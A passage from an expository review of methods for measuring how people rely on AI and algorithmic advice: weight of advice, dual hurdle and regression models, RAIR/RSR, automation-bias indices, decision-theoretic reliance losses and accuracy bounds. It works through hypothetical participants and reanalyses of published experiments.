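| Group 2 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the aid makes a gross error, three times as many people in Group 2 as in Group 1 will adopt it in full, even though the average weight of advice is the same in both groups. The adoption rate may well be more important than the average weight for measuring overreliance.

Himmelstein and Budescu describe a reanalysis of the data that Schultze and colleagues collected on distances between European capitals. People gave close advice little weight mainly because they declined it at the first stage. Their general tendency to favour their own estimates came mainly from the second stage, where they compromised but stayed nearer to their own number. An average weight combines these two habits, and an intervention meant to correct one could easily leave the other unchanged.

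In a 2026 meta-analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied the model to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Bailey and colleagues had used averages, which cannot show how many people ignored or adopted the advice. Helmer and colleagues found that people most often compromised and relatively rarely adopted the advice in full. But responses varied a great deal across studies and participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. The low adoption rate is mildly reassuring about overreliance in this kind of experiment. It is weaker evidence about tasks where people can save themselves work by copying the aid's answer, because participants here had already made their own estimates.

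The model cannot represent weights below 0 or above 1, so researchers must still drop or truncate them, and truncating adds false cases of declining and adopting. Rounding can also add false cases, because a person who means to go 97% of the way from 200 to 300 may just write 300. Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as a low-effort decision and the second as a high-effort one. Researchers cannot confirm this from the weights alone, because someone may think hard about the advice and then reject it.

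### Mixed-effects regression

In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024) propose replacing the ratio calculated for every trial with a regression that predicts the final estimate and infers the weights from the whole dataset. The basic version has two levels.

The first level describes the final estimate that person *i* gives on question *j*:

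final<sub>*ij*</sub> = initial<sub>*ij*</sub> + *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> × (advice<sub>*ij*</sub> − initial<sub>*ij*</sub>) + error<sub>*ij*</sub>

This is the WOA formula rearranged, with an error term for everything else that might shift the answer. The second level describes the weight:

*w*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *b*<sub>0</sub> + person<sub>*i*</sub> + question<sub>*j*</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> × predictor<sub>*ij*</sub>

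Here *b*<sub>0</sub> is the typical weight when the predictor is zero. The person term accounts for some people following advice more than others, and the question term accounts for people relying on advice more for some questions than for others. If the predictor is, for example, whether the advice came from an algorithm, *b*<sub>1</sub> is the extra weight people give to algorithmic advice.

In the jar of coins example, without the predictor, if the typical weight is 0.40, this person usually weights advice 0.10 more than others do, and advice on this question gets 0.05 less weight than on most, then the expected weight is 0.45. The model therefore predicts a final estimate of 200 + 0.45 × 100 = 245. The person said 240, so the error is −5. Fitting the model means finding the combination of typical weight, spread across people and across questions, and predictor effects that makes the observed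 answers most likely.

This avoids dividing by the gap. When the advice equals the initial estimate, the middle term is zero and the trial stays in the analysis. The person who went from 298 to 310 after hearing 300 no longer has a weight of 6. With a weight of 0.4, the model predicts 298.8, and the remaining 11.2 is error. Answers that go past the advice or away from it can also stay in.

Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz, in *Time for an Update*, used this approach to study how people respond to scientific evidence. They asked 297 people how likely 20 psychological hypotheses were to be true, such as whether hungry people are more cooperative. Participants then saw the results of 4 to 12 invented studies and answered again. The share of studies that supported the hypothesis served as the advice.

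The weights varied far more between people (a standard deviation of 0.24) than between hypotheses (0.05). People who rated their own expertise at the top of the scale gave the evidence about 0.31 less weight than those at the bottom, even though nobody had studied these hypotheses before. The peak at moderate distances appeared only when the team added a curved term after the planned analysis, so this study supports it only weakly.

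Regression can also handle several pieces of advice, each with its own weight. The ratio can do this only if people report a new estimate after each piece or the researcher assumes that every piece counts equally. *Advanced Statistical Modeling of Ecological Constraints in Information Sampling and Utilization* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, used regression for experiments in which people sampled advice one piece at a time. The estimated weights correlated moderately to strongly with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

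The method depends on several assumptions:

- The weights on the advice and on the initial estimate add up to one. If someone raises every answer by ten on a second look, whatever the advice, the basic model may mistake part of that drift for reliance.
- The errors follow a bell curve with the same spread throughout. In a task that mixes distances of 50 and 5,000 kilometres, errors on the long ones will be much bigger and will dominate the fit, unless the researcher rescales the answers first.
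- People's weights also follow a bell curve. If half of them ignore advice and the rest adopt it, the model will describe a typical person who doesn't exist. The dual hurdle model is better suited to such data.

Neither regression nor the ratio can show that the advice caused the movement. As with switch rates, showing this requires a control group that gets no advice. The first experiment by Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt had such a group, whose members made two estimates of every distance. Participants who expect advice may also give a different initial estimate, which changes the starting point for all these methods.

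### Do people give more weight to algorithms?

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave the same numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The result attracted attention because many researchers had expected a general aversion to algorithms. The study predates today's chatbots. Two later reanalyses show how much its conclusion depends on the measure.

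Rebholz and colleagues' regression replicated the overall finding that laypeople gave algorithms more weight than human advisers, while experts gave less weight to advice in general and did not distinguish between the two sources. But Himmelstein and Budescu report that in the dual hurdle model, experts as well as laypeople were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice outright, and that the preference for algorithms came from this first stage, not from how people compromised between their own estimate and the advice. Both results could be true, because outright adoption is rare and a modest rise in it would have little effect on the average weight given to advice.

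More recent experiments on AI advice have had mixed results. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* compared advice from a company's AI, a personal AI and a human expert. Participants gave the company's AI 0.056 less weight than the expert (p = 0.18) and the personal AI 0.028 less (p = 0.48). Neither difference is significant, but the p-values imply that any advantage for either AI over the expert was probably no more than about 0.05. Another team reported that people preferred algorithmic advice, at the same symposium where Helmer and colleagues presented their meta-analysis. The choice of human adviser could explain some of the disagreement. Bailey and colleagues found that people move further towards experts than towards strangers, so people may give AI advice more weight than a random participant's advice but not more than a specialist's.

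People can also like AI advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants chatted with an AI or a human adviser before deciding how much money to give to charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but donations did not differ between people advised by the AI, people advised by a human and people who received no advice. The experiment did not measure weight of advice, which requires a specific recommended number that a conversation may not produce.

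## Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Because the switch rate and the weight of advice ignore whether the advice was right, Schemmer and colleagues use two rates, one for trials where the person should switch to the aid's answer and one for trials where they should not:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = 011 ÷ (011 + 010)

relative self-reliance (RSR) = 101 ÷ (101 + 100)

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people correct a wrong initial answer when the advice is right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they keep a right initial answer when the advice is wrong. Higher is better for both.

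On 16 trials, Ana's first answer was wrong and the aid's advice was right. She took the advice on 8 of these, so her RAIR is 50%. On another 16, her first answer was right and the advice was wrong. She kept her answer on 8 of these, so her RSR is 50%. Ben's RAIR is 24 ÷ 40 = 60% and his RSR is 8 ÷ 10 = 80%. He scores higher on both measures, although he and Ana have the same error-trial rate.

Both formulas leave out trials where the person and the aid agree from the start. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which contains the first version of the measure, gives an example of how those trials can mislead. An aid is right on 10 trials and wrong on 10. A person's initial answers are right on 8 of the trials where the aid is right and on 2 of the trials where it is wrong. Suppose this person never changes an answer. In a two-choice task, their final answers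 match 8 of the 10 right recommendations and 8 of the 10 wrong ones, which looks like heavy reliance. On the four trials with initial disagreement, their RAIR is 0% and their RSR is 100%, as they should be for someone who ignores the aid.

### Plotting the two rates

With RAIR on the horizontal axis and RSR on the vertical axis, each person becomes a point in a square.

| | RAIR (horizontal) | RSR (vertical) |
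|---|---|---|
| Takes all right advice and no wrong advice | 100% | 100% |
| Always keeps their own answer | 0% | 100% |
| Always adopts the aid's answer | 100% | 0% |
| Ana | 50% | 50% |
| Ben | 60% | 80% |

People who switch equally often whether the aid is right or wrong fall on the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right, where the two rates add up to 100%. Ana is on this line, and Ben is above it because he takes 60% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice.

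In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues judged both rates against a coin flip, so relative self-reliance (RSR) below 50% meant overreliance and relative AI reliance (RAIR) below 50% meant underreliance. This test is crude because someone who takes 45% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice would count as underreliant, although they tell the two apart far better than someone who takes half of each, which is exactly on both cutoffs.

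The 2023 version requires the person and the aid together to be more accurate than either alone. To beat the aid, a person has to keep more right answers against wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice:

RSR × (101 + 100) > (1 − RAIR) × (011 + 010)

For Ana the two sides are 8 and 8, and her final accuracy is 80%, the same as the aid's. For Ben they are 8 and 16, and he finishes at 72%. Schemmer and colleagues present this formula as the whole condition, but it covers only the comparison with the aid. To beat their own unaided accuracy, people must also gain more from right advice than they lose to wrong advice:

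RAIR × (011 + 010) > (1 − RSR) × (101 + 100)

Ben passes this test easily (24 against 2), while Ana again only breaks even (8 against 8).

### The link to the switch rate

In a two-choice task, exactly one of the two is right whenever the person and the aid disagree. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the aid is right. The person switches on a share of those equal to RAIR, and on a share of the rest equal to 1 − RSR, so:

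switch rate = *q* × RAIR + (1 − *q*) × (1 − RSR)

The aid is right in half of its disagreements with Ana and 80% of those with Ben:

- Ana: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%
- Ben: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52%

If Ben's aid were right in only half of their disagreements, his switch rate would drop to 40% even if he treated right and wrong advice as before.

He et al. also report accuracy on trials with initial disagreement, which is another weighted average of the same rates, *q* × RAIR + (1 − *q*) × RSR. This accuracy is 50% for Ana and 64% for Ben.

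When a task has more than two options, the person and the aid can disagree and both be wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses RAIR and RSR in a task where people choose between a common cold, influenza and dengue. If a participant says cold, the AI says influenza and the patient has dengue, the trial counts towards the switch rate but not towards RAIR or RSR, so the equation needs a third term for these trials.

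### Explanations and fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure in their experiment on fake hotel reviews. Participants practised on two reviews with feedback, then judged 16 without feedback, answering each once before and once after seeing the model's prediction. The model was 86% accurate on the full set of reviews, but the researchers chose eight reviews it had classified correctly and eight it had misclassified. The analysis covers 199 people.

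| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Initial accuracy | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Final accuracy | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Participants without explanations switched their answers in 30% of the disagreements where the model was right (the RAIR) and 28% of those where it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between right and wrong advice. Their RSR of 72% therefore seems to reflect a general tendency to keep their own answers, although Schemmer and colleagues take it as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

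With explanations, the figures were 39% and 31%. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people did not simply switch more often, since that would have lowered RSR significantly. But their test is compatible with anything from a fall in RSR of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so it can't rule out that people simply switched more often.

The change in accuracy is better evidence. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points without explanations and rose by 2.5 points with them, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Because the model was wrong on half of the reviews, indiscriminate switching would not have produced that gain. But neither group was significantly more accurate with the model than without it, so neither met the researchers' standard for appropriate reliance.

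People who reported more trust in the model had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as one would expect if they switched to its advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The results for confidence are unclear. According to the paper's text, confidence rose more with explanations, but the results table shows a larger rise in the group without them (0.19 against 0.06 on a seven-point scale).

In a later experiment with 274 participants, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) tested explanations that highlighted important features, showed similar examples, or did both. They found no evidence that any of these improved reliance compared with advice alone. Participants relied more on wrong advice when the explanations included examples, even though these explanations seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

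### Limits of the two rates

Each rate uses only a fraction of the trials. In the hotel-review experiment, a typical participant had about four trials that counted towards RAIR and four that counted towards RSR. A rate of 50% based on four trials has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Averages over a hundred people can still be informative, but one person's position in the square is a poor measure of that person's reliance.

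A participant's RAIR or RSR is sometimes undefined. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the AI was wrong on two of the six questions in each batch, so a participant's RSR for a batch was based on at most two trials. Anyone whose initial answers to both questions were wrong has no RSR for that batch. If people had a 40% chance of getting each one right, this would happen to 36% of them. Excluding participants with an undefined rate biases the sample, because the weakest participants are the most likely to have no RSR and the strongest are the most likely to have no RAIR.

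The two rates also leave out errors that the person and the aid share. Ben's RSR of 80% covers only ten of his aid's 20 errors, because he had made the other ten himself. If a warning led him to correct five of those ten, his accuracy would rise by five points and neither rate would change. Someone who shared 19 of the aid's 20 errors and kept their right answer in the remaining case would have an RSR of 100%.

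Like other outcome-based measures, both rates don't account for the expected benefit of a choice, so a sensible policy can score badly. Ben's aid is right in 80% of their disagreements. If he had no way of telling when it was wrong, his best policy would be to switch every time, which would raise his final accuracy from 72% to 80% but reduce his RSR to zero.

### Did the aid's influence help or harm?

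Campagner and colleagues object that RAIR and RSR use too few trials and are hard to interpret. Their alternative, which builds on earlier work by Cabitza and others, keeps all eight patterns. Some of its measures show how much the aid changed people's decisions, and others show whether those changes were improvements.

The *influence index* is the chance-corrected agreement between a person's final answers and the aid's advice, minus the same figure for their initial answers. If both answers are equally common, the corrected agreement is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. Ana's then rises from 0.36 to 0.68, an index of 0.32, and Ben's rises from 0 to 0.52, an index of 0.52. The index does not depend on whether the advice was right.

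*Deference orientation* is the number of switches to right advice minus the number of switches to wrong advice, divided by the total number of changed answers. It ranges from −1, when every switch is to wrong advice, to +1, when every switch is to right advice. Ana scores 0 because she switched to right and wrong advice equally often, while Ben scores 22 ÷ 26, or +0.85. Much of Ben's score comes from the aid usually being right when it disagrees with him. If he switched at random, he would still average about +0.6.

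Two odds ratios describe the harmful patterns. *Automation bias* compares how often people give up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they keep it. *Self-anchoring bias* compares how often people keep a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they correct it. With *N* for the number of trials:

automation bias = [100 ÷ (*N* − 100)] ÷ [101 ÷ (*N* − 101)]

self-anchoring bias = [010 ÷ (*N* − 010)] ÷ [011 ÷ (*N* − 011)]

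In these formulas, 100, 101, 010 and 011 stand for the number of trials with each pattern. A ratio above 1 means the harmful response was more common. Ana scores 1 on both. Ben scores 0.23 for automation bias, from (2 ÷ 98) ÷ (8 ÷ 92), and 0.60 for self-anchoring bias.

In practice, using all *N* trials adds almost nothing to the precision of these ratios, although Campagner and colleagues say it can make them more precise than RSR and RAIR. Ben's automation bias of 0.23 is close to the simple ratio of 2 to 8, or 0.25, and its uncertainty comes almost entirely from those two small counts. Trials where he and the aid agreed can't show how he responds when it wrongly contradicts him.

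The team also combines several patterns into one *appropriate reliance* score:

appropriate reliance = (011 + 101 + 001 + 111 with higher confidence + 000 with lower confidence) ÷ *N*

The terms for shared answers make this score very sensitive to the confidence ratings. If Ana's and Ben's confidence never changed, Ana would score 16% and Ben 32%. If their confidence rose every time the aid agreed with them, Ana would score 80%, higher than Ben's 72%. Ana's reliance would go from "insufficient" to "excellent" on the scale that Cabitza and colleagues propose, even though her answers would be the same.

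### Four medical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then gave a final diagnosis. They report 330 clinicians, but the groups they describe add up to 314. The endoscopy study accounts for 274 of the clinicians and about 12,000 of the 15,000 decisions, so the combined figures mostly describe that study.

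| | Knee MRI | Spine X-ray | ECG | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 12 | 7 | 21 | 274 |
| Cases | 120 | 12 | 20 | up to 90 |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| Agreement rate | 71% | 72% | 79% | 81% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.90 |

The MRI and X-ray studies have almost the same agreement rate, but for different reasons. The radiologists who read the MRI scans barely responded to the AI and agreed with it mainly because they had already reached the same diagnosis. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they rarely switched to its diagnosis. Their self-anchoring bias of 6.94 corresponds to a RAIR of roughly 13%. The orthopaedists who read the X-rays moved towards the AI much more, and their self-anchoring bias of 0.20 corresponds to a RAIR of around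 80%. That last figure is very uncertain because the study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

The influence index of zero for the radiologists is probably too low, because Campagner and colleagues also report the index for subgroups of the radiologists, and all of those values are positive, from 0.03 to 0.18.

A high index does not mean that the advice helped, although Campagner and colleagues sometimes read it that way. The orthopaedists with low confidence had an index of 0.46, compared with 0.16 for the more confident ones, but the changes the low-confidence group made were slightly more often for the worse than for the better.

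The paper concludes that explanations made clinicians less responsive to correct advice in the MRI and ECG studies, but the ECG evidence is doubtful. Novices had an influence index of 0.41 for the AI's advice alone and 0.08 for advice with an explanation. However, they saw the explanation only after revising their diagnosis in response to the advice. Their agreement with the AI went from 82% after the advice to 86% after the explanation, so the 0.08 seems to measure the explanation's additional effect, at a point when less disagreement remained. The researchers had also deliberately made 40% of the explanations wrong or not fully relevant.

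### Misuse and disuse

In the newest form of the scheme, Cabitza and colleagues reanalyse these studies with endoscopy split into three tasks. They call each 100 trial misuse and each 010 trial disuse. Ana has eight cases of each, while Ben has two of misuse and 16 of disuse.

"Deference" in this version is the switch rate. The earlier paper's "deference strength" divides the same switches by all trials, including those where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so the two figures for the radiologists, 13% and 3%, are compatible. But the appropriate reliance score for the ECG study is 0.52 in one paper and 0.17 in the other, with the same formula. The papers may have handled the confidence ratings differently.

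Across the six tasks, clinicians switched in 28% of disagreements (95% interval 22 to 33%). Cabitza and colleagues report the two biases as logarithms, so zero means no bias. They give pooled values of −1.50 for automation bias and +0.70 for self-anchoring bias in their table, but −1.83 and +0.56 in their text. Under both sets of values, clinicians took correct advice about a third of the time and wrong advice somewhat less than a fifth of the time. These rates are close to the 34% and 20% that Berger and colleagues estimated from a different set of experiments.

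Cabitza and colleagues find more disuse than misuse and conclude that automation bias was negligible. These findings partly overlap, because reluctance to change an answer lowers the score for automation bias and raises the score for self-anchoring bias. For example, a clinician who switched in 28% of disagreements, whether the AI was right or wrong, would score about −0.94 for automation bias and +0.94 for self-anchoring bias. The clinicians in these studies scored lower than that on both, so they were reluctant to switch but had some ability to tell when they should.

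## Separating how much people rely from how well they choose when to rely

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that outcome-based measures can give a sensible policy a bad score. They argue that these measures confuse how likely the aid was to be right with whether the person made good use of what they could know about that likelihood.

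Outcome measures can also seem to contradict each other. Ben looks overreliant because he follows 60% of the aid's wrong advice and rejects only 20% of its right advice. But he is less accurate overall than the aid, so he would have done better by following it more. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published studies, where people assisted by AI do worse than the AI alone, but researchers blame the wrong advice that people accepted.

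Another complaint about outcome measures is that they count each trial as either a success or a failure. If the advice turns out wrong, following an aid that had a 49% chance of being right gets the same score as following one that had a 5% chance, though the first is nearly harmless and the second is a serious misjudgment.

### The benchmarks

Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same choices. They treat the final decision as a choice between the person's initial answer and the aid's. The payoff can be money, points or the share of right answers.

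The *reliance level* is the probability that the person submits the aid's answer when it differs from their own. With two options, this is the switch rate.

The *rational baseline* is the payoff of the better of two blind policies, always keeping one's own answer or always taking the aid's.

The *rational benchmark* is the payoff of someone who sees the case and both answers, knows from this information how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. Even this person makes errors, because the information may not settle which answer is right. The appropriate reliance level is the share of disagreements in which this person takes the aid's answer. Real people overrely if they take the aid's answer more often than that, and underrely if they take it less often.

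The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the payoff the same ideal decision-maker would get if they had to take the aid's answer exactly as often as the real person did, but chose the cases where the aid has the greatest advantage.

The shortfall between the rational benchmark and the person's actual payoff then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark

discrimination loss = mis-reliant benchmark − actual payoff

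Reliance loss comes from switching too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from switching in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the rational benchmark and the rational baseline, which is the most that the person and the aid could gain by combining their answers. In a revised version, they add that explanations of the aid's advice don't change the benchmark. An explanation is derived from the case and the aid's answer, so it gives the ideal decision-maker no new information.

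### The two losses for Ana and Ben

Suppose first that nothing about a case indicates whether the aid is right. The aid is right in half of its disagreements with Ana, so her final accuracy is 80% whether she switches to its answer always, never or some of the time. She therefore can't lose accuracy by relying too much or too little, which is why Guo and colleagues measure lost payoff rather than distance from the ideal reliance level.

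Ben, by contrast, would do best to switch every time. His reliance level is 52% when it should be 100%, so he underrelies and loses eight points.

Ben does seem to have some clues about when to switch, though. Choosing his 26 switches at random would have given him an expected accuracy of 65.6%, well below the 72% he achieved. Suppose some images are clear and others blurry, and the aid does better on the clear ones. When Ana disagrees with the aid, it is right on 12 of 16 clear images and 4 of 16 blurry ones. When Ben disagrees with it, it is right on 38 of 40 clear images and 2 of 10 blurry ones. The ideal decision-maker would take the aid's answer on clear images and keep the person's answer on blurry ones.

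| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | 80% | 80% |
| Rational benchmark | 88% | 86% |
| Appropriate reliance level | 50% | 80% |
| Actual reliance level | 50% | 52% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 88% | 73.4% |
| Actual accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| Reliance loss | 0 points | 12.6 points |
| Discrimination loss | 8 points | 1.4 points |

Ana switches exactly as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. Ben chooses his cases fairly well but switches far too rarely. Choosing better couldn't make up for that, because at a reliance level of 52% even an ideal decision-maker would score below the 80% Ben could get by copying the aid. Ana would benefit from learning to look at image quality, while Ben mainly needs to know how good the aid is.

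The losses are easier to compare in points than as shares of the possible gain. Ben's reliance loss is 210% of the six points that he and the aid could gain by combining their answers. When there are no clues, the possible gain is zero, so the shares are undefined.

Whether someone should follow advice also depends on the stakes. If missing a real problem is harmful enough, a doctor should act on warnings even when most of them are false alarms. A measure based on whether the advice turned out to be right would count most of those decisions as overreliance.

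### Estimating the benchmark

In a real experiment nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers estimate them from the data. If there are only a few kinds of case, they can count how often the aid beat the person on each kind. Counting doesn't work for hotel reviews or exam questions, because every text is different.

Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate. The upper estimate treats every case as a separate kind. Since each case has only one right answer, the imagined decision-maker then knows in advance whether the person or the aid is right, and fails only when both are wrong. This would put the benchmark at 96% for Ana and 90% for Ben.

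The upper estimate is too high because it overfits, meaning that it includes successes due to chance that nobody could have predicted. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether the person or the aid is right in each disagreement. Nobody could expect to choose correctly more than half the time, but a benchmark fitted to each case separately would be 100%. If researchers grouped the cases into random pairs and picked whichever source did better in each pair, the benchmark would average 75%. With groups of ten, it would average 62%. On new cases, all of these rules would average 50%.

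To get the lower estimate, the researchers use an algorithm to sort similar cases into groups, find the better source for each group, and test the result on data they had set aside. Using more groups brings the estimate closer to the true benchmark, but it also increases overfitting because each group has fewer cases. The researchers choose the number of groups to balance closeness to the benchmark against overfitting. This estimate tends to be too low because grouping discards some information. They gauge the uncertainty by repeating the calculations on random resamples of the data.

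In a two-choice task, the upper estimate reduces both losses to simple counts. With *N* trials, and assuming that people never abandon an answer the aid has confirmed:

reliance loss = |010 − 100| ÷ *N*

discrimination loss = 2 × (the smaller of 010 and 100) ÷ *N*

A person can make two kinds of error: switching to the aid's answer when it is wrong, and not switching when it is right. With perfect hindsight, they could correct one error of each kind by moving a switch from a trial where the aid was wrong to one where it was right, which leaves the number of switches unchanged. Only the unpaired errors require a change in how often the person switches. Ana has eight errors of each kind, so she loses 0 points from how often she switches and 16 from which trials she switches on. Ben has 16 errors of one kind and two of the other, so he loses 14 points from how often he switches and 4 from which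 trials he switches on.

The upper estimate therefore brings back the problem that Guo and colleagues set out to solve. If a person follows advice that was probably right but turns out to be wrong, the estimate again counts this as an error, now called discrimination loss or reliance loss.

### Three older experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments, using the upper estimate for the main results and the lower one as a check. They report that their conclusions held under both.

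Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. They concluded that people did better, and accepted more of the AI's advice, when the display gave more information about it. Berger and colleagues, who used the same data, report that people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, the rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI's own accuracy, so people had little to add, and they did worse than the AI under every display. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than either alone.

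They also compared a display that highlighted influential words with one that stated the AI's overall accuracy. Reliance loss was similar for both displays, but discrimination loss was lower for people who saw the accuracy figure. They suggest that the figure helped people recognise when the AI was likely to be right. That explanation is hard to accept without further evidence, because the figure was the same for every review.

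In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The reanalysis covers one of these tasks, answering multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance, because explanations seemed to help when the AI was right and harm when it was wrong.

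Guo and colleagues agree that people took the AI's answer more often than they should have, but find that this reduced their performance very little. The mis-reliant benchmark was close to the rational benchmark under every display, so nearly all of the loss came from choosing poorly when to rely on the AI. Warning these participants to trust the AI less would have helped them little. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should instead help people recognise the kinds of question on which the AI tends to fail.

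The main result is less striking than it looks because it uses the upper estimate. When people wrongly accept advice about as often as they wrongly reject it, that estimate attributes nearly all of the loss to discrimination, even if nobody could have told the cases apart. The check with grouped questions is therefore stronger evidence. In that check, discrimination was still the main source of loss, and reliance contributed modestly.

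*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. One group answered before seeing the algorithm's prediction and could then revise, while the other saw the prediction from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, the group that answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. People in this group relied on the algorithm closer to the right amount overall, but they were no better at choosing when to rely on it.

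Participants gave both a yes-or-no prediction and a probability, and Guo and colleagues conclude that they did better at the probability task. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The score for a probability is one minus the squared error, so someone who always answers 50% earns 0.75, while someone who flips a coin on the yes-or-no question averages 0.5. It is fairer to compare aided and unaided scores within each task. People with the algorithm's help beat the unaided human score on probabilities but not on yes-or-no answers.

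All three reanalyses have a more basic weakness. The reliance level depends on what people would have answered without the aid, and the published framework assumes that they make a prediction before seeing the aid's. In these experiments, participants who saw the AI's answer from the start never made that prediction, so the reanalyses have to substitute other data, such as answers from people who worked unaided. The revised version by Guo and colleagues assumes only that people are *able* to make their own prediction, which lets the framework apply more widely but doesn't supply the missing answers.

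The framework also covers only choices between two recommendations, so it doesn't fit numerical estimates, where people often compromise. And a large discrimination loss doesn't show whether people misjudged when the aid was reliable or when they themselves were.

### The range of accuracy at a given agreement rate

Schoeffer and colleagues separate the amount of reliance from its quality without using initial answers, so their method suits concurrent designs. They measure the amount by the agreement rate, which they call adherence. They say people overrely if they follow the aid more often than it is right, and underrely if they follow it less often than it is right.

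Suppose an aid is right on 70 of 100 two-choice cases and a person follows it on 70. At best, the person follows all 70 right recommendations and overrides all 30 errors, for an accuracy of 100%. At worst, the person follows all 30 errors and 40 right recommendations and overrides the other 30 right ones, for an accuracy of 40%. Someone who follows the aid on a random 70 cases has an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

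If *A* is the agreement rate and *a* the aid's accuracy, the limits are:

lowest accuracy = |*A* + *a* − 1|

highest accuracy = 1 − |*A* − *a*|

A person can therefore beat the aid only if they follow it in more than a fraction 2*a* − 1 of cases. This threshold is 40% for an aid that is right 70% of the time, and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. A doctor who overrides a quarter of the recommendations of a 90% accurate aid will do worse than the aid, however well they choose which ones to override.

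The same accuracy can also come from very different behaviour. In an example that Schoeffer and colleagues give, people follow a 70% accurate aid half the time, at random, and are right on 50% of cases. Two new displays each raise their accuracy to 60%:

| | Agreement rate | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original display | 50% | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50% |
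| Display 1 | 30% | 30 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 60% |
| Display 2 | 90% | 60 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 60% |

With display 1, people catch every error the aid makes but also reject much of its good advice. With display 2, they follow every error, and the few times they override the aid, they are wrong. The displays would look equally effective in a study that reported only accuracy, but display 2 would be useless to a hospital that keeps doctors involved to catch the aid's errors.

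To measure quality, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate where a person's accuracy falls within the possible range:

*Q* = (actual accuracy − lowest accuracy) ÷ (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy)

Display 1 scores 1 and display 2 scores 0. The paper describes *Q* as independent of the aid's accuracy and uses it to compare studies. In an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), people followed an AI in 86% of cases although it was right in only 67%, and *Q* was 0.29. In an earlier experiment by the paper's own research team, people followed an AI in 60% of cases when it was right in 57%, and *Q* was 0.53.

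The aid's accuracy does affect *Q*, however, because it limits the values *Q* can take. When people follow an aid more often than it is right, someone who chooses at random when to follow it has an expected *Q* of 1 − *a*. That is 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second, so about 0.10 of the 0.24 difference in *Q* comes from the aid's accuracy rather than from how well people chose. People chose slightly worse than random in the first experiment and somewhat better in the second.

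*Q* also reflects people's own knowledge of the task. Ana scores 0.50 and Ben scores 0.40, although Ana switches equally often whether the aid is right or wrong and Ben can tell the difference. Ana scores higher because her own answers are usually right, so she tends to agree with right advice and disagree with wrong advice before she considers it. Researchers can't separate knowledge of the task from skill at judging the aid unless they record people's initial answers.

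People who can't tell right advice from wrong can also beat an aid by luck in a short experiment. If an aid is right on seven of ten cases and someone overrides it on three at random, they beat it when at least two of those overrides fall on its three errors. Schoeffer and colleagues put the chance of this at 18%. If the aid is right 60% of the time and the person overrides it at random on five of 100 cases, the chance is 31%. One participant outperforming the aid is therefore weak evidence of good judgment, but luck would be a much less likely explanation if the average across many participants beat the aid.

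### Detecting the aid's errors

Signal detection theory describes an alarm by its sensitivity and its cutoff, and it can describe a person judging an aid in the same way. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who supervise AI. Sensitivity is how well the supervisor can distinguish faulty outputs from sound ones, and response bias is how much evidence of a fault they need before reporting it. A supervisor who reports few errors may be unable to detect them or reluctant to report them, and these problems call for different remedies.

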